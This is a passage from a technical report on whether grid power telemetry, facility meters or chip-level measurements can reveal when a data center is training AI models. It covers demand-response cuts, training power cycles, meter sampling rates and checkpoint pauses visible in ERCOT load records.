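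Even when its assumptions hold, this method gives only a minimum for the training load. The campus has 200 megawatts of training, but if the utility asks for a 30-megawatt cut, the meter will show a cut of only 30. The contract usually sets the size of the cut. In Phoenix the cut was 25 percent because that was the target, and ERCOT's test for non-controllable loads penalizes cutting too much. *PowerSlider* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that demand response programs commonly ask commercial and industrial customers for cuts of 5 to 20 percent.

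"Deferrable" also covers much more than training, as the four Phoenix mixes show. The cluster had 32 machines with eight chips each, and each job's tier indicates how far it could slow down. The last column below assumes that every machine draws the same power and power falls in proportion to speed.

| Phoenix mix | Machines training or fine-tuning | Machines whose work could slow down | Deepest cut the tiers would allow |
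|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 of 32 | 26 of 32 | 36% |
| 2 | 18 of 32 | 18 of 32 | 25% |
| 3 | 16 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 35% |
| 4 | 28 of 32 | 28 of 32 | 38% |

Mixes 1 and 3 could reduce power by almost the same amount, although mix 1 had far more training and fine-tuning. The inference jobs in mix 3 were all in tiers that allowed some delay. Someone who assumed that all deferrable work was training would have estimated twice the actual number of training machines in mix 3.

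#### Cuts from user-facing inference

It is also becoming less safe to assume that operators won't slow user-facing inference to save power. A language model first processes the prompt, then generates the answer piece by piece. Processing the prompt depends on the chip's computing speed, so a slower clock delays it almost in proportion. Generating the answer often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory, so the clock can slow considerably before users notice.

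Li and colleagues built a system that uses this difference and tested it on recorded patterns of requests. Cutting power by 5 to 20 percent had almost no effect on performance. With models that don't write out long chains of reasoning, the system still answered requests on time after a 60 percent cut. Reasoning models tolerated cuts less well. Under heavy load, a 30 percent cut reduced on-time output to about 78 percent of normal.

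Another method sends some questions to smaller models, which use less power. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing*, simulated this method in a data center with 10,000 chips, using a week of real request patterns. The simulated data center could cut its power by up to 16 percent and achieved 90 percent of the requested change in about ten seconds. The 16 percent figure assumes that a small model could answer any question well enough, which would rarely be true of a real service.

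Still, these results mean that a site with no training at all could meet many utilities' requests.

#### Cuts with no change in computing

A data center can draw less power from the grid without slowing its computing by using stored energy or paired generation. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, lists both as options alongside shifting workloads.

The rebound in power use after a reduction may not show whether a site used batteries or postponed its jobs, because recharging batteries and running postponed jobs both use extra power.

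In the Ashburn trial, computing work moved to Chicago instead of waiting. A utility in Virginia would see only a drop in power use. To find the work that moved, an outsider would need power readings from Chicago and a reason to connect the two sites. The increase at the Chicago cluster was only about 5 percent of its 60 kilowatts, which would be easy to miss at a busy data center.

Cooling can also contribute. *Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers* (Ji, Crozier and Liska, 2026) simulates a data center that chills its coolant before an expensive hour and then lets it warm up. The simulation ran 150 synthetic jobs on 100 servers and raised the price of electricity from $10 to $30 per megawatt-hour for one hour. Power fell by about 12 kilowatts. About 8 of these came from cooling, and most of the rest came from small jobs that the scheduler could move without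 delaying anything else. Cooling supplied no more at higher prices, so it can account for a small, short cut but not a deep one.

#### The effect of the schedule

In a simulation by Ji and colleagues, the depth of a power cut was a poor measure of how much work could be deferred. Every job could wait, but the data center could reduce its power by 19.6 percent with 100 jobs in the queue and by only 4.9 percent with 200, because the servers were then nearly full and there was little room to catch up later. A site full of training jobs might therefore offer a shallower cut than a half-empty one.

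Advance information about jobs mattered even more. The 12-kilowatt reduction came from a scheduler that had information only on jobs that had already arrived. With information on all five days of jobs in advance, it could cut power by about 71 kilowatts in the same hour with the same jobs and machines. An AI company that plans its training months ahead might come closer to the higher figure than a cloud company with thousands of unpredictable customers.

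*Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (Su, Du and Wang, 2026) uses a one-day record of 7,828 jobs on an Alibaba computing cluster to estimate how much the cluster could reduce its power use by starting batch jobs later. The cluster could cut its load of about 540 kilowatts by about 11 kilowatts (2 percent) over a 25-minute period if it used only the slack already in the schedule. If each job could also be delayed for an extra period as long as its own running time, the reduction rose to about 32 kilowatts, or 6 to 7 percent.

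These cuts are much smaller than the ones in Phoenix, partly because of the control method. Su and colleagues assumed that nobody could interrupt a job once it had started, so even a large training run already under way would contribute nothing to the cut. If Conductor had been able to pause or cap the same jobs, the cut could have been deeper.

When Su and colleagues scheduled jobs in 60-minute blocks instead of 5-minute blocks, the available power reduction shrank because fewer jobs could move. Two companies with identical work could therefore offer different amounts of flexibility because one planned in longer blocks.

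#### Duration and price

How long a power reduction lasts is another clue to its cause. In one of Su and colleagues' cases, the cluster could sustain a 10-kilowatt reduction for 340 minutes but a 20-kilowatt reduction for only 120 minutes. Grid batteries typically last two to four hours, according to Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius. A large reduction that lasted ten hours would be hard to explain with cooling or an ordinary battery, though on-site generators could account for it. If an outsider could rule out generators and a transfer of work to another site, slower computing would be the most likely explanation.

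In Texas, ERCOT publishes controllable loads' bids after 60 days, and the prices may help show what a data center would cut. In Ji and colleagues' simulation, reductions at prices below about $600 per megawatt-hour came mainly from cooling and from small jobs with time to spare. Delays that cost the company revenue became common only above $3,000. If a data center offered to cut a few megawatts at $50 but another 150 only at $3,000, the larger block would probably be computing that the company was reluctant to delay.

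That still would not identify the work as training. The prices in the simulation depend on the assumption that each chip earns $2.30 an hour from paying customers. A company training its own model would not lose that income by delaying jobs, and Ji and colleagues expect that it might delay them at a lower price.

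## Whether grid telemetry is fast enough to show the training cycle

The rhythm of a data center's power use might identify training directly, whereas the size and price of a cut in its power use reveal little about what it is computing. The readings that loads send to ERCOT are probably too slow to show this rhythm for most training runs, because a load sends one reading every two seconds and a training cycle typically takes about one second. A somewhat faster meter at the same grid connection might be enough, and some utilities already have much faster instruments on their grids for other purposes.

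### Why training has a rhythm and inference does not

The training cycle comes from chips calculating and exchanging results in sync. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centers and grids together, the same step change in power appears at the rack, the substation and the grid connection.

Ko and Zhu (2025) modeled this load in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In their model, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Calculation takes 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange. The length of each cycle varies at random by about 10 percent.

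Estimates of how far power drops in each cycle vary widely. *EasyRider* gives the example of a run on 50,000 chips whose power drops from 35 megawatts to 7 each time the chips communicate. The shape of the cycle also depends on the model. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, can spend more than half of each cycle communicating, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes a faster ripple of 5 to 30 hertz on top of the high-power phase in some runs.

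Inference lacks the regular power cycle of training because the mix of requests keeps changing and each new prompt briefly raises power use. A large service also runs many copies of a model independently, so their power fluctuations partly cancel out. The total power of 100 equal groups of chips typically swings only about 10 times as much as that of one group if they fluctuate independently, compared with 100 times as much if they rise and fall in step.

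### Finding the rhythm with a facility meter

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a single power meter could detect training at a simulated data center. One large training run used 90 percent of the peak power available for AI work. Four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. For comparison, the researchers replaced the large run with inference and kept the smaller jobs, so the detector had to find a large run among smaller jobs.

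The pace of a real run wanders, since an overheated chip or a congested network can slow it for anything from seconds to hours. The researchers therefore built a detector that could follow a moving rhythm through five minutes of readings. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the average power and divide the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
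3. Compare each frequency with the typical strength in the same frame, so that a general rise in activity does not look like a rhythm.
4. Find the path from frame to frame that stays on the strongest frequencies. Every change of frequency lowers the score, and bigger changes lower it more.
5. Average the score along the best path and report training if it exceeds a threshold.

The fourth step uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best path without scoring every possible one. Researchers have used similar trackers in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. The method works because random fluctuations might make one frequency strong in one frame but rarely keep neighboring frequencies strong for five minutes.

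Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold to give false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without the large run. The tracker then detected every large run whose pace was steady or wandered moderately, and 96 percent of runs whose pace wandered the most in their tests. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of steady runs but only 23 percent of those that wandered moderately.

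A 1 percent false-alarm rate is still high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site with no large training run would set off about three false alarms daily. An overseer would need to combine the results of many periods before accusing anyone.

### The slowest meter that works

The researchers then simulated meters that took readings less often or averaged the power over a longer time, to see when detection would fail.

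| Simulated meter | Large runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, no averaging | Nearly all |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 33% |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds, no averaging | No better than chance |

The meter therefore needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A longer average blends the cycle's high and low phases, no matter how often the meter reports.

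A meter that takes two readings a second can correctly measure only cycles of up to 1 hertz. Faster cycles show up at a false, lower frequency, where the tracker often found them. Many meters prevent this by filtering out fast changes. A meter with a sharp filter of this kind would need to take about 3.4 readings a second to cover every frequency the tracker searches.

Power equipment between the chips and the meter can also make runs harder to detect. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that suppressed at least 90 percent of the variation at around 1 hertz, the tracker found only 45 to 63 percent of runs.

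ERCOT's two-second telemetry matches the last row of the table. The result in that row is partly due to the tracker's design. The tracker searches only above 0.3 hertz, and readings taken every two seconds cannot represent anything faster than 0.25 hertz, so it had nothing to search. Another method might look for the false pattern at lower frequencies, so it is worth working out what that pattern would look like.

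### The training cycle in program data

Suppose the hypothetical 300-megawatt campus runs a training job whose cycle repeats at 0.9 hertz. The chips calculate for 70 percent of each cycle and use 60 megawatts less for the rest, so the campus alternates between 300 and 240 megawatts. Suppose also that nothing smooths the swing and that the meter records instantaneous power.

Readings taken every two seconds from the start of a cycle would be 300, 240, 300, 300 and 300 megawatts, and this sequence would then repeat. Power would appear to dip once every ten seconds, or at 0.1 hertz.

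The false frequency is the distance between the true frequency and the nearest multiple of the sampling rate. Readings every two seconds have a sampling rate of 0.5 hertz. ERCOT updates a controllable load's set point every four seconds, so a record kept for checking performance might have readings only that often, at a rate of 0.25 hertz. For the four-second record:

*Apparent frequency = |0.9 − (4 × 0.25)| = 0.1 Hz*

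The two-second record also shows 0.1 hertz, because 1 hertz is a multiple of both sampling rates. But the apparent frequency is a poor guide to the true one, since cycles of 0.4, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.4 hertz would also appear at 0.1 hertz in both records, as would a pump that actually switched on every ten seconds.

#### The effect of uneven timing

The regular dip every ten seconds also depends on perfect timing. With 10 percent random variation in the length of each cycle, the errors build up, and the power no longer varies at a single frequency. Kimpson and colleagues give a formula for how far the variation spreads:

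*Width ≈ 2π × (timing variation)² × frequency = 2π × 0.1² × 0.9 Hz ≈ 0.06 Hz*

On a fast meter, this spread of frequencies appears as a narrow spike that stands out because it covers about 4 percent of the range the tracker searches. Four-second readings can show only frequencies from zero to 0.125 hertz, and the same spread would cover nearly half of that range. It would cover about a quarter of the range that two-second readings can show.

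The tracker depends on the training cycle standing out from the typical level at other frequencies. If the cycle fills half the range, few other frequencies are left for comparison. Variations in the run's pace would spread it further, and the same low frequencies contain slower changes in load, such as cooling adjustments. Someone with ERCOT's readings might notice that the campus's power fluctuated a lot, but power at a site running inference can fluctuate just as much.

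#### Averages and snapshots

Averaging removes the cycle much more thoroughly. For a smooth, regular wave, the share of the swing that can survive is:

*Largest share remaining = 1 ÷ (π × frequency × averaging time) = 1 ÷ (π × 0.9 × 300) ≈ 0.12%*

For the campus, 0.12 percent of 60 megawatts is about 0.07 megawatts. ERCOT's accuracy rules allow an error of about 9 megawatts for a load of this size. Over the 15-minute periods that Minnesota Power uses for billing, at most 0.04 percent of the swing would remain.

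The public files contain snapshots taken every five minutes instead of averages. A single snapshot can't show a cycle. It would show only whether the campus was drawing 300 megawatts or 240 at that moment. About 270 cycles pass between snapshots, and by then the accumulated timing errors typically amount to more than a full cycle. The two levels would therefore appear in random order, with about 70 percent of snapshots showing the higher one. An analyst could easily mistake this for small jobs starting and stopping.

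| Record | Appearance of an unsmoothed 0.9 Hz cycle |
|---|---|
| At least 2 instant readings a second | A clear rhythm that a tracker can follow |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds | A false 0.1 Hz pattern spread over a quarter of the visible range |
| 1 reading every 4 seconds | A false 0.1 Hz pattern spread over nearly half of the visible range |
| 5-minute average | At most 0.12% of the swing |
| 5-minute snapshot | One point, with no cycle |

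### Slower rhythms and faster grid instruments

Some training runs have power cycles slow enough for ERCOT's telemetry to follow. Readings every two seconds can represent a pattern that takes longer than four seconds to repeat. *EasyRider* reports equipment tests on a power trace with its largest dips about 22 seconds apart. Readings every two seconds would capture each repetition 11 times, and even readings every four seconds would capture it five or six times. Connecting such a pattern to training would still require other evidence, since cooling and other equipment can also cycle at that pace.

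The best evidence from a real grid comes from the Virginia utility Dominion. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that Dominion recorded a data-center workload cycling at about 0.40 hertz, or once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook the swings for a grid stability problem. Readings taken every two seconds would be too slow to follow this cycle, but Dominion had a year of data from synchrophasors, precise grid recorders that commonly report 30 or 60 times a second.

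Synchrophasors are much faster than the minimum meter in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation. A utility could therefore have a record of the training cycle even if its demand response program collected nothing useful. The utility would need a recorder that measured the data center separately from other customers, and it would still have to work out what caused the rhythm in the recording.

Limits on power swings could lead utilities to install meters fast enough to measure them, but could also give data-center owners a reason to reduce the swings. Southern Company limits how much a facility's power can vary at the grid connection, to 10 megawatts for variations between 0.1 and 5 hertz and 2.5 megawatts for those between 5 and 55 hertz. Checking the upper end of that range would take more than 110 readings a second. The campus's 60-megawatt swing would almost certainly exceed the 10-megawatt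 limit, so its owner would have to smooth the load.

#### Comparing several sites

A grid operator has another advantage over an overseer with a single meter because it receives readings from many sites. If one training run is spread across several campuses, their power use may rise and fall together.

In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tried to detect synchronized swings in data-center load from simulated readings taken once a second. Utilities use SCADA systems to monitor and control equipment remotely. Three simulated data centers, each using 200 to 250 megawatts, ran 0.3 training cycles per second. The method calculated what share of their short-term load fluctuation followed a common pattern and raised an alarm if that share stayed high.

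It flagged 52 percent of the periods in which the sites were moving together and gave false alarms in 20.8 percent of the others. It caught only five of 13 episodes, and most of the eight it missed were short.

This is weak evidence that ordinary grid telemetry could identify training. All three sites were training throughout the simulation, so it did not test whether the method could tell training from inference. The researchers also labeled the episodes using correlations from the same data that the detector used. The readings were twice as frequent as those ERCOT receives, and the training cycle was three times slower than the campus's.

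### Why chip-level measurements work better

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identified training by measuring the chips themselves. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy across 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. It used only one set of readings a second, which seems to contradict the finding that a facility meter needs at least two.

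The classifier used nine values read from each chip every second, including its power, temperature, memory use, clock speed and data traffic. A chip fills its memory and moves data differently when training than when answering requests, and the classifier could use those differences without following every training cycle.

A facility meter provides only one of those nine values, as a total for the whole site. In the London trial, a cluster of 96 chips had a capacity of 130 kilowatts. At the same power per chip, the campus's 200 megawatts of training would supply about 150,000 chips. Rahman and Tajdari's method would collect more than a million values a second from them, whereas ERCOT gets one power reading every two seconds. No later analysis could separate that site-wide reading into values for individual chips. The method is also untested at that scale, since the largest machine in the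 study had eight chips.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables supplying a single chip and took about 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

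The most distinctive part of training was the parameter update, when the chip mainly moves data in memory and draws less power than during the calculations around it. Keeping only one reading in 256 reduced accuracy only to about 95 percent, but that still left about 38,000 readings a second. The probe does not detect variations slower than 34 hertz, and two-second telemetry cannot represent any faster than 0.25 hertz, so the two methods use entirely different parts of the signal.

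A third approach checks whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded one chip's supply current while it was idle or running inference, then looked for readings that did not match. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second periods that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

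The monitor depends heavily on complete recordings of normal behavior. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor sounded an alarm almost continuously whenever the chip was idle. An overseer could record one chip's normal behavior in a few hours, but a campus has a changing mix of jobs, cooling and equipment, so its total power might stop matching the recordings within days.

These chip-level studies and the facility-meter study also tested detection against operators who tried to hide training. Detection generally stayed high but fell in the hardest cases.

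All of the chip-level methods need access that a demand response program does not provide. Someone has to install a probe on the hardware or get trustworthy readings from inside it. A meter at the grid connection is much easier to install, but its readings lack most of the detail that the chip-level methods capture.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

The 96 percent figure comes entirely from simulated power. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements, but they could not test it against data from a large AI data center because companies treat such data as proprietary. The inference model has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how serving software works and did not check it against measured power. They tried to make the tracker's task hard by giving inference larger fluctuations than training in the range it searches. If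 real inference has a steadier rhythm than they assumed, the tracker could raise many more false alarms.

Better data is becoming available, but it is not yet measured at the facility level. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power used by training, fine-tuning and inference ten times a second on up to 16 machines in a US national laboratory. That is fast enough for the tracker, but the readings come from sensors in the machines, and the researchers used a model to scale them up to a whole facility. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), an open collection of measured power traces, covers fine-tuning and inference, with training across several machines and facility-level measurements planned.

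Measuring a single chip is a poor substitute for these measurements. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw of one Nvidia A100 by only about 0.4 percent, because a chip working alone never has to wait for others.

#### Loads that look like training

Even a perfect meter would detect only a repeating schedule, and loads other than training can have one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several with a similar rhythm, including a non-AI program that ran in a loop, a power controller that switched back and forth, and an inference service that received requests in regular waves. Even with more features than the tracker's score alone, the detector classified each of these loads as training in at least 97 percent of recordings.

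Ordinary data centers could produce some of these patterns. A company that repeatedly runs the same large evaluation might create a steady cycle without training anything. The A100's power management also caused an oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz whenever the chip's workload varied. This oscillation should fade in a large cluster because the chips' controllers are not synchronized.

Dominion found that power in an area of its grid with many data centers oscillated at almost 15 hertz for about two hours. The owner of one facility confirmed that its backup power equipment was responsible. The oscillation was too fast to be confused with the main training cycle, but nobody could have identified its cause from the frequency alone.

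An overseer could list each site's known rhythms and ignore them. But someone would first have to study the site's equipment, and part of the appeal of a meter is that it needs no access to the building.

#### Batteries and smoothing

The training cycle may also become harder to see because data centers have good reason to reduce the rapid power swings it causes, which can damage generators and other equipment. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, examines ways to do this. Nvidia describes controls on its GB200 chips that limit how quickly power can rise or fall and keep it above a minimum level.

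*EasyRider* adds batteries and filters to each rack. When the chips pause, the battery charges, and when they resume, it supplies part of the extra power. In tests on a 10-kilowatt prototype, a sudden 80 percent drop in the rack's power reached the grid as a gradual decline over tens of seconds.

If the campus installed this equipment and set it to limit changes to 10 percent of each rack's maximum power per second, about 2 percent of a 0.9 hertz swing would get through, according to *EasyRider*'s control equation. The campus's 60-megawatt swing would shrink to about 1 megawatt, in a total load of nearly 300 megawatts.

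*Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) shows that a repeating load keeps the same basic frequency after smoothing if the smoothing equipment behaves as a linear system, meaning that its output scales in proportion to its input. A fast and very precise meter might therefore detect the remaining ripple, but standard telemetry would be even less likely to detect it than it would be without smoothing.

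A large enough battery could flatten the load completely. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an overseer could then place a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries were inside the racks, the overseer would need meters there too.

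## Starts, pauses and ends of training runs in five-minute load records

ERCOT's two-second telemetry can show a training run stopping for a few minutes or ending, though it is usually too slow to show the training cycle. The public record, which has one reading of each controllable load every five minutes, can sometimes show these events too. If a single run uses most of a site's power, its end would appear as a large drop that lasts for hours or days. Shorter pauses often fall between readings, and other events can cause the same drop.

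### How far and how fast power changes

Chips keep drawing power when a training run stops, unless someone switches them off. Mughees and colleagues write that a training site can fall within seconds from nearly full power toward an idle level of 20 to 25 percent. Vercellino and colleagues measured a machine idling at about 420 watts, or 12 percent of the 3,520 watts its processors can draw. Their figure leaves out fans and networking equipment, which may explain part of the difference.

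Earlier examples treated the paused chips at the invented 300-megawatt campus as drawing no power, but idle chips still draw some. At an idle level of 25 percent, the training load would fall from 200 megawatts to 50, and the total campus load from 300 to 150. At 12 percent, the total would fall to 124 megawatts. The campus could still reach its lower limit of 100 megawatts by switching the idle machines off.

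Saving a checkpoint may cause a shallower drop. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (Ma, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from a cluster of 2,336 chips, where power fell from about 0.45 megawatts to below 0.3. If training power at the campus also fell by a third, the site's load would drop to about 233 megawatts.

A training site's power draw can change sharply in less than a second. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, measured a 50-megawatt block of a 200-megawatt training site. According to *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers*, the block's power changed at up to 1.9 times its rating per second over about 250 milliseconds. If the rating is the block's own 50 megawatts, that is about 24 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A five-minute record would show only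 the levels before and after, so a reader could not tell a sudden crash from an orderly four-minute shutdown.

A training run can continue after a deep fall in load. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* describes a NERC warning that a large data center's demand may drop by 300 megawatts within moments when one phase of training ends, then return just as suddenly. Developers also pause training to test the model. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 machines, power swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, particularly during these tests.

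Starts can take longer. In the same study, fine-tuning jobs took about three minutes to ramp up while the software loaded the model and data. In five-minute readings, a start at the campus would look like a rise from 150 to 300 megawatts over one or two rows. A restart after a crash would look the same, so the time spent at the lower level is a better clue to what happened. Ten minutes at 150 megawatts suggests a recovery, while three days suggests the company had to wait for new work.

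No published meter record from a large AI training site appears to show training runs starting, pausing or ending, and real sites may behave less neatly than the invented campus.

### How long pauses and restarts last

The best evidence on restarts is a Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that a run on about 100,000 GPUs will have a failure every 18 minutes. After each failure, an ordinary synchronous run has to replace the failed GPU, reconnect all the others, load the last checkpoint and complete a slow first step. At this scale, restarting takes up to ten minutes, which can leave only eight of every 18 minutes for training.

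Meta's new method splits the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. If a chip fails, its group restarts while the others keep running. The team tested the method once at full scale, with 12 groups and about 98,000 chips spread over four buildings. Losing a group stalled the whole run for about three minutes instead of ten, and the team expected to halve the stall by fixing two software problems.

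The new method would also make a crash harder to recognize in a power record. At the campus, a full restart would cut power by 150 megawatts for ten minutes. With 12 groups, training would stall for about three minutes, then run for several minutes with one group missing. The missing group would lower the site's power by only about 12.5 megawatts.

Smaller runs lose less time to recovery. Salpekar and colleagues report that it took 3 to 5 percent of chip time on a run with about 32,000 chips. Even if power fell to idle throughout that time, only about 9 to 14 of a day's 288 five-minute readings would show the drop.

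Estimates of how long checkpoints pause a run vary more widely. Ma and colleagues simulated pauses of roughly 90 to 150 seconds. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* assumes 15 to 30 minutes but gives no measurement to support this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a design for 512 chips that saves a checkpoint every five to ten minutes without stopping the run. The design would recover from a failure in less than two minutes by continuing with fewer machines, or in about five by bringing in a replacement.

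The longest estimate is hard to reconcile with how often large runs save their work. Meta's system saves its state every 100 steps of about 20 seconds each, or roughly every 33 minutes. If each save stopped training for 15 to 30 minutes, the chips would be idle for a third to almost half of the time. Pauses of seconds or a few minutes are much more plausible for a run like this.

Meta uses a "power smoother" to prevent abrupt changes in power draw when all the chips stall, so even a fast meter might not show a sharp drop.

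### What five-minute snapshots catch

If a pause can begin at any point between two of the public readings, the chance of catching it is:

*Chance of catching a pause = length of pause ÷ 5 minutes*

A pause shorter than five minutes may not appear in five-minute load records, but a longer one is certain to appear at least once if power stays down throughout.

| Event | Length | Appearance in five-minute snapshots |
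|---|---|---|
| Short checkpoint (invented) | 30 seconds | Caught 10% of the time |
| Checkpoint in simulations by Ma and colleagues | 90–150 seconds | Caught 30–50% of the time |
| Stall with Meta's new method, from Salpekar and colleagues | 3 minutes | Caught 60% of the time |
| Full restart, from Salpekar and colleagues | 10 minutes | Two snapshots |
| Checkpoint assumed in *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* | 15–30 minutes | Three to six snapshots |

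Suppose the campus pauses for 30 seconds every hour to save a checkpoint, and its power falls to 150 megawatts each time. Over 30 days it would pause 720 times, and about 72 of the pauses would appear in the public record as isolated low readings among 8,640 rows. If chance alone determined which pauses were recorded, the number would usually be between 56 and 88. An analyst might recognize a checkpoint schedule because the gaps between low readings would be close to whole numbers of hours.

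That calculation assumes that the timing of the pauses drifts relative to ERCOT's dispatch runs. If the pauses came exactly every hour and the dispatch runs exactly every five minutes, each pause would fall at the same point between two readings, and the record would show all 720 pauses or none of them. The timing probably does drift, because training software often schedules pauses by steps instead of minutes and ERCOT's dispatch runs are only approximately five minutes apart.

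ERCOT itself would have a much better record. With a reading every two seconds, it would receive about 15 readings during each pause. A utility's five-minute averages would also include every pause, but each pause would lower the average by only 15 megawatts. In a 15-minute average, the drop would be 5 megawatts, which a change in cooling could easily cause.

Frequent failures would be obvious even in the public record. If a run failed every 18 minutes and took ten minutes to restart, about 160 of each day's 288 snapshots would show the lower load. If each stall lasted three minutes, about 48 would. An outsider could see that work at the site kept stopping, but might mistake one repeatedly failing run for many short jobs.

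### Instructed and uninstructed changes

The dispatch instruction helps distinguish a curtailment from a change inside the site. In a curtailment, ERCOT lowers the instruction first and the load follows, whereas the load falls first when a job ends on its own.

The table shows three ways the campus's load could fall from 300 megawatts to 150. Each cell gives the maximum power consumption, the dispatch instruction and the measured consumption, in that order.

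| Time (invented) | Curtailment | Job ends, maximum unchanged | Job ends, maximum lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | 300 / 300 / 299 MW | 300 / 300 / 299 MW | 300 / 300 / 299 MW |
| 2:05 p.m. | 300 / 150 / 299 MW | 300 / 300 / 150 MW | 300 / 300 / 150 MW |
| 2:10 p.m. | 300 / 150 / 151 MW | 300 / 300 / 150 MW | 150 / 150 / 150 MW |

By 2:10, the campus has an instruction to use 150 megawatts in both the first and last cases. The earlier row shows that in the last case its power use fell before the instruction did. Someone who looked only at the 2:10 instruction and consumption would miss this and might conclude that ERCOT had ordered both reductions.

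ERCOT's definition of maximum power consumption does not support the inference that a site has stopped a job whenever its consumption and reported maximum both fall without an instruction. *Section 2* (2024), the definitions section of ERCOT's market rules, describes the maximum as a limit on sustained consumption that the scheduling entity sets and continuously updates. If a run ends but the chips still work, the campus can still use 300 megawatts and does not need to lower its maximum.

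The company may lower its maximum anyway. ERCOT checks how closely a controllable load follows its instructions, and a campus with no work for its chips would do badly on that check if ERCOT kept telling it to use 300 megawatts. The company could avoid this by lowering either its maximum or its bids.

A cooling failure could produce the same rows as the last case in the table, because broken equipment also lowers the amount of power the site can use. A fall in the maximum therefore suggests that the company does not expect to use the power soon, but the reason could be either too little work to run or failed equipment. An unchanged maximum makes it somewhat more likely that the chips are working but idle, unless the scheduling entity was slow to update the figure.

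Five-minute readings can also miss the order of events. If the job ended at 2:01 and the scheduling entity lowered the maximum at 2:03, all three numbers would be 150 by the 2:05 reading. The lower maximum would still be a reason to doubt that ERCOT had ordered the cut, since an instruction to reduce power does not change how much the site is able to use.

### Other explanations for a fall in power

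#### Faults on the grid

Data centers sometimes disconnect when a fault disturbs the grid's voltage. Mughees and colleagues report that ERCOT identified 26 events between January 2023 and September 2025 in which cryptocurrency sites lost more than 100 megawatts of load. Consumption fell by 17 to 95 percent. In July 2024, a transmission line fault in Virginia led data centers to move about 1,500 megawatts onto backup systems, and a similar event in July 2026 involved more than 3,000 megawatts. Cuthrell (2026) reports in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* that such losses contributed to NERC's highest level of alert.

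The size of a drop in load helps distinguish the end or pause of a training run from a site disconnecting or switching to its own power. At the campus, a 95 percent reduction would leave 15 megawatts, far too little to run inference and cooling while the training chips sat idle, so the site would almost certainly have disconnected or switched to its own power. A 17 percent reduction would leave 249 megawatts, which could just as easily mean that a smaller job had finished. An outsider could check whether other sites nearby lost load at the same moment.

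#### Transmission charges

Transmission charges can also lead a company to cut power without an instruction. *Co-Located Load & Generation in ERCOT* (Moorty, 2025) puts the expected saving at more than $50,000 a year for each megawatt a customer cuts during all four summer peaks. If the campus could cut 150 megawatts during those peaks, it would save at least $7.5 million a year.

Each peak lasts only 15 minutes, but its timing is uncertain, so load records might show several two-hour drops on hot afternoons, with a full recovery each evening. Crashes would be unlikely to follow that pattern.

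#### Generators and batteries

A data center that shares a grid connection with a generator typically has one settlement meter, which records only the net flow over each 15 minutes. On that meter, starting a 150-megawatt generator would look the same as ending a training run that drew 150 megawatts.

Backup generators and batteries can register in a category that ERCOT does not dispatch, which leaves them free to "chase prices", as Moorty puts it. Registering them as full market resources is less attractive to a data center with a lot of backup power. In Moorty's example, a 400-megawatt site with 500 megawatts of backup could then sell only the surplus 100 megawatts. A drop in load that coincides with high prices is therefore especially weak evidence that a training run has paused or ended, because the site may have switched to backup power. This will be less of a problem for controllable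 loads once ERCOT requires separate metering.

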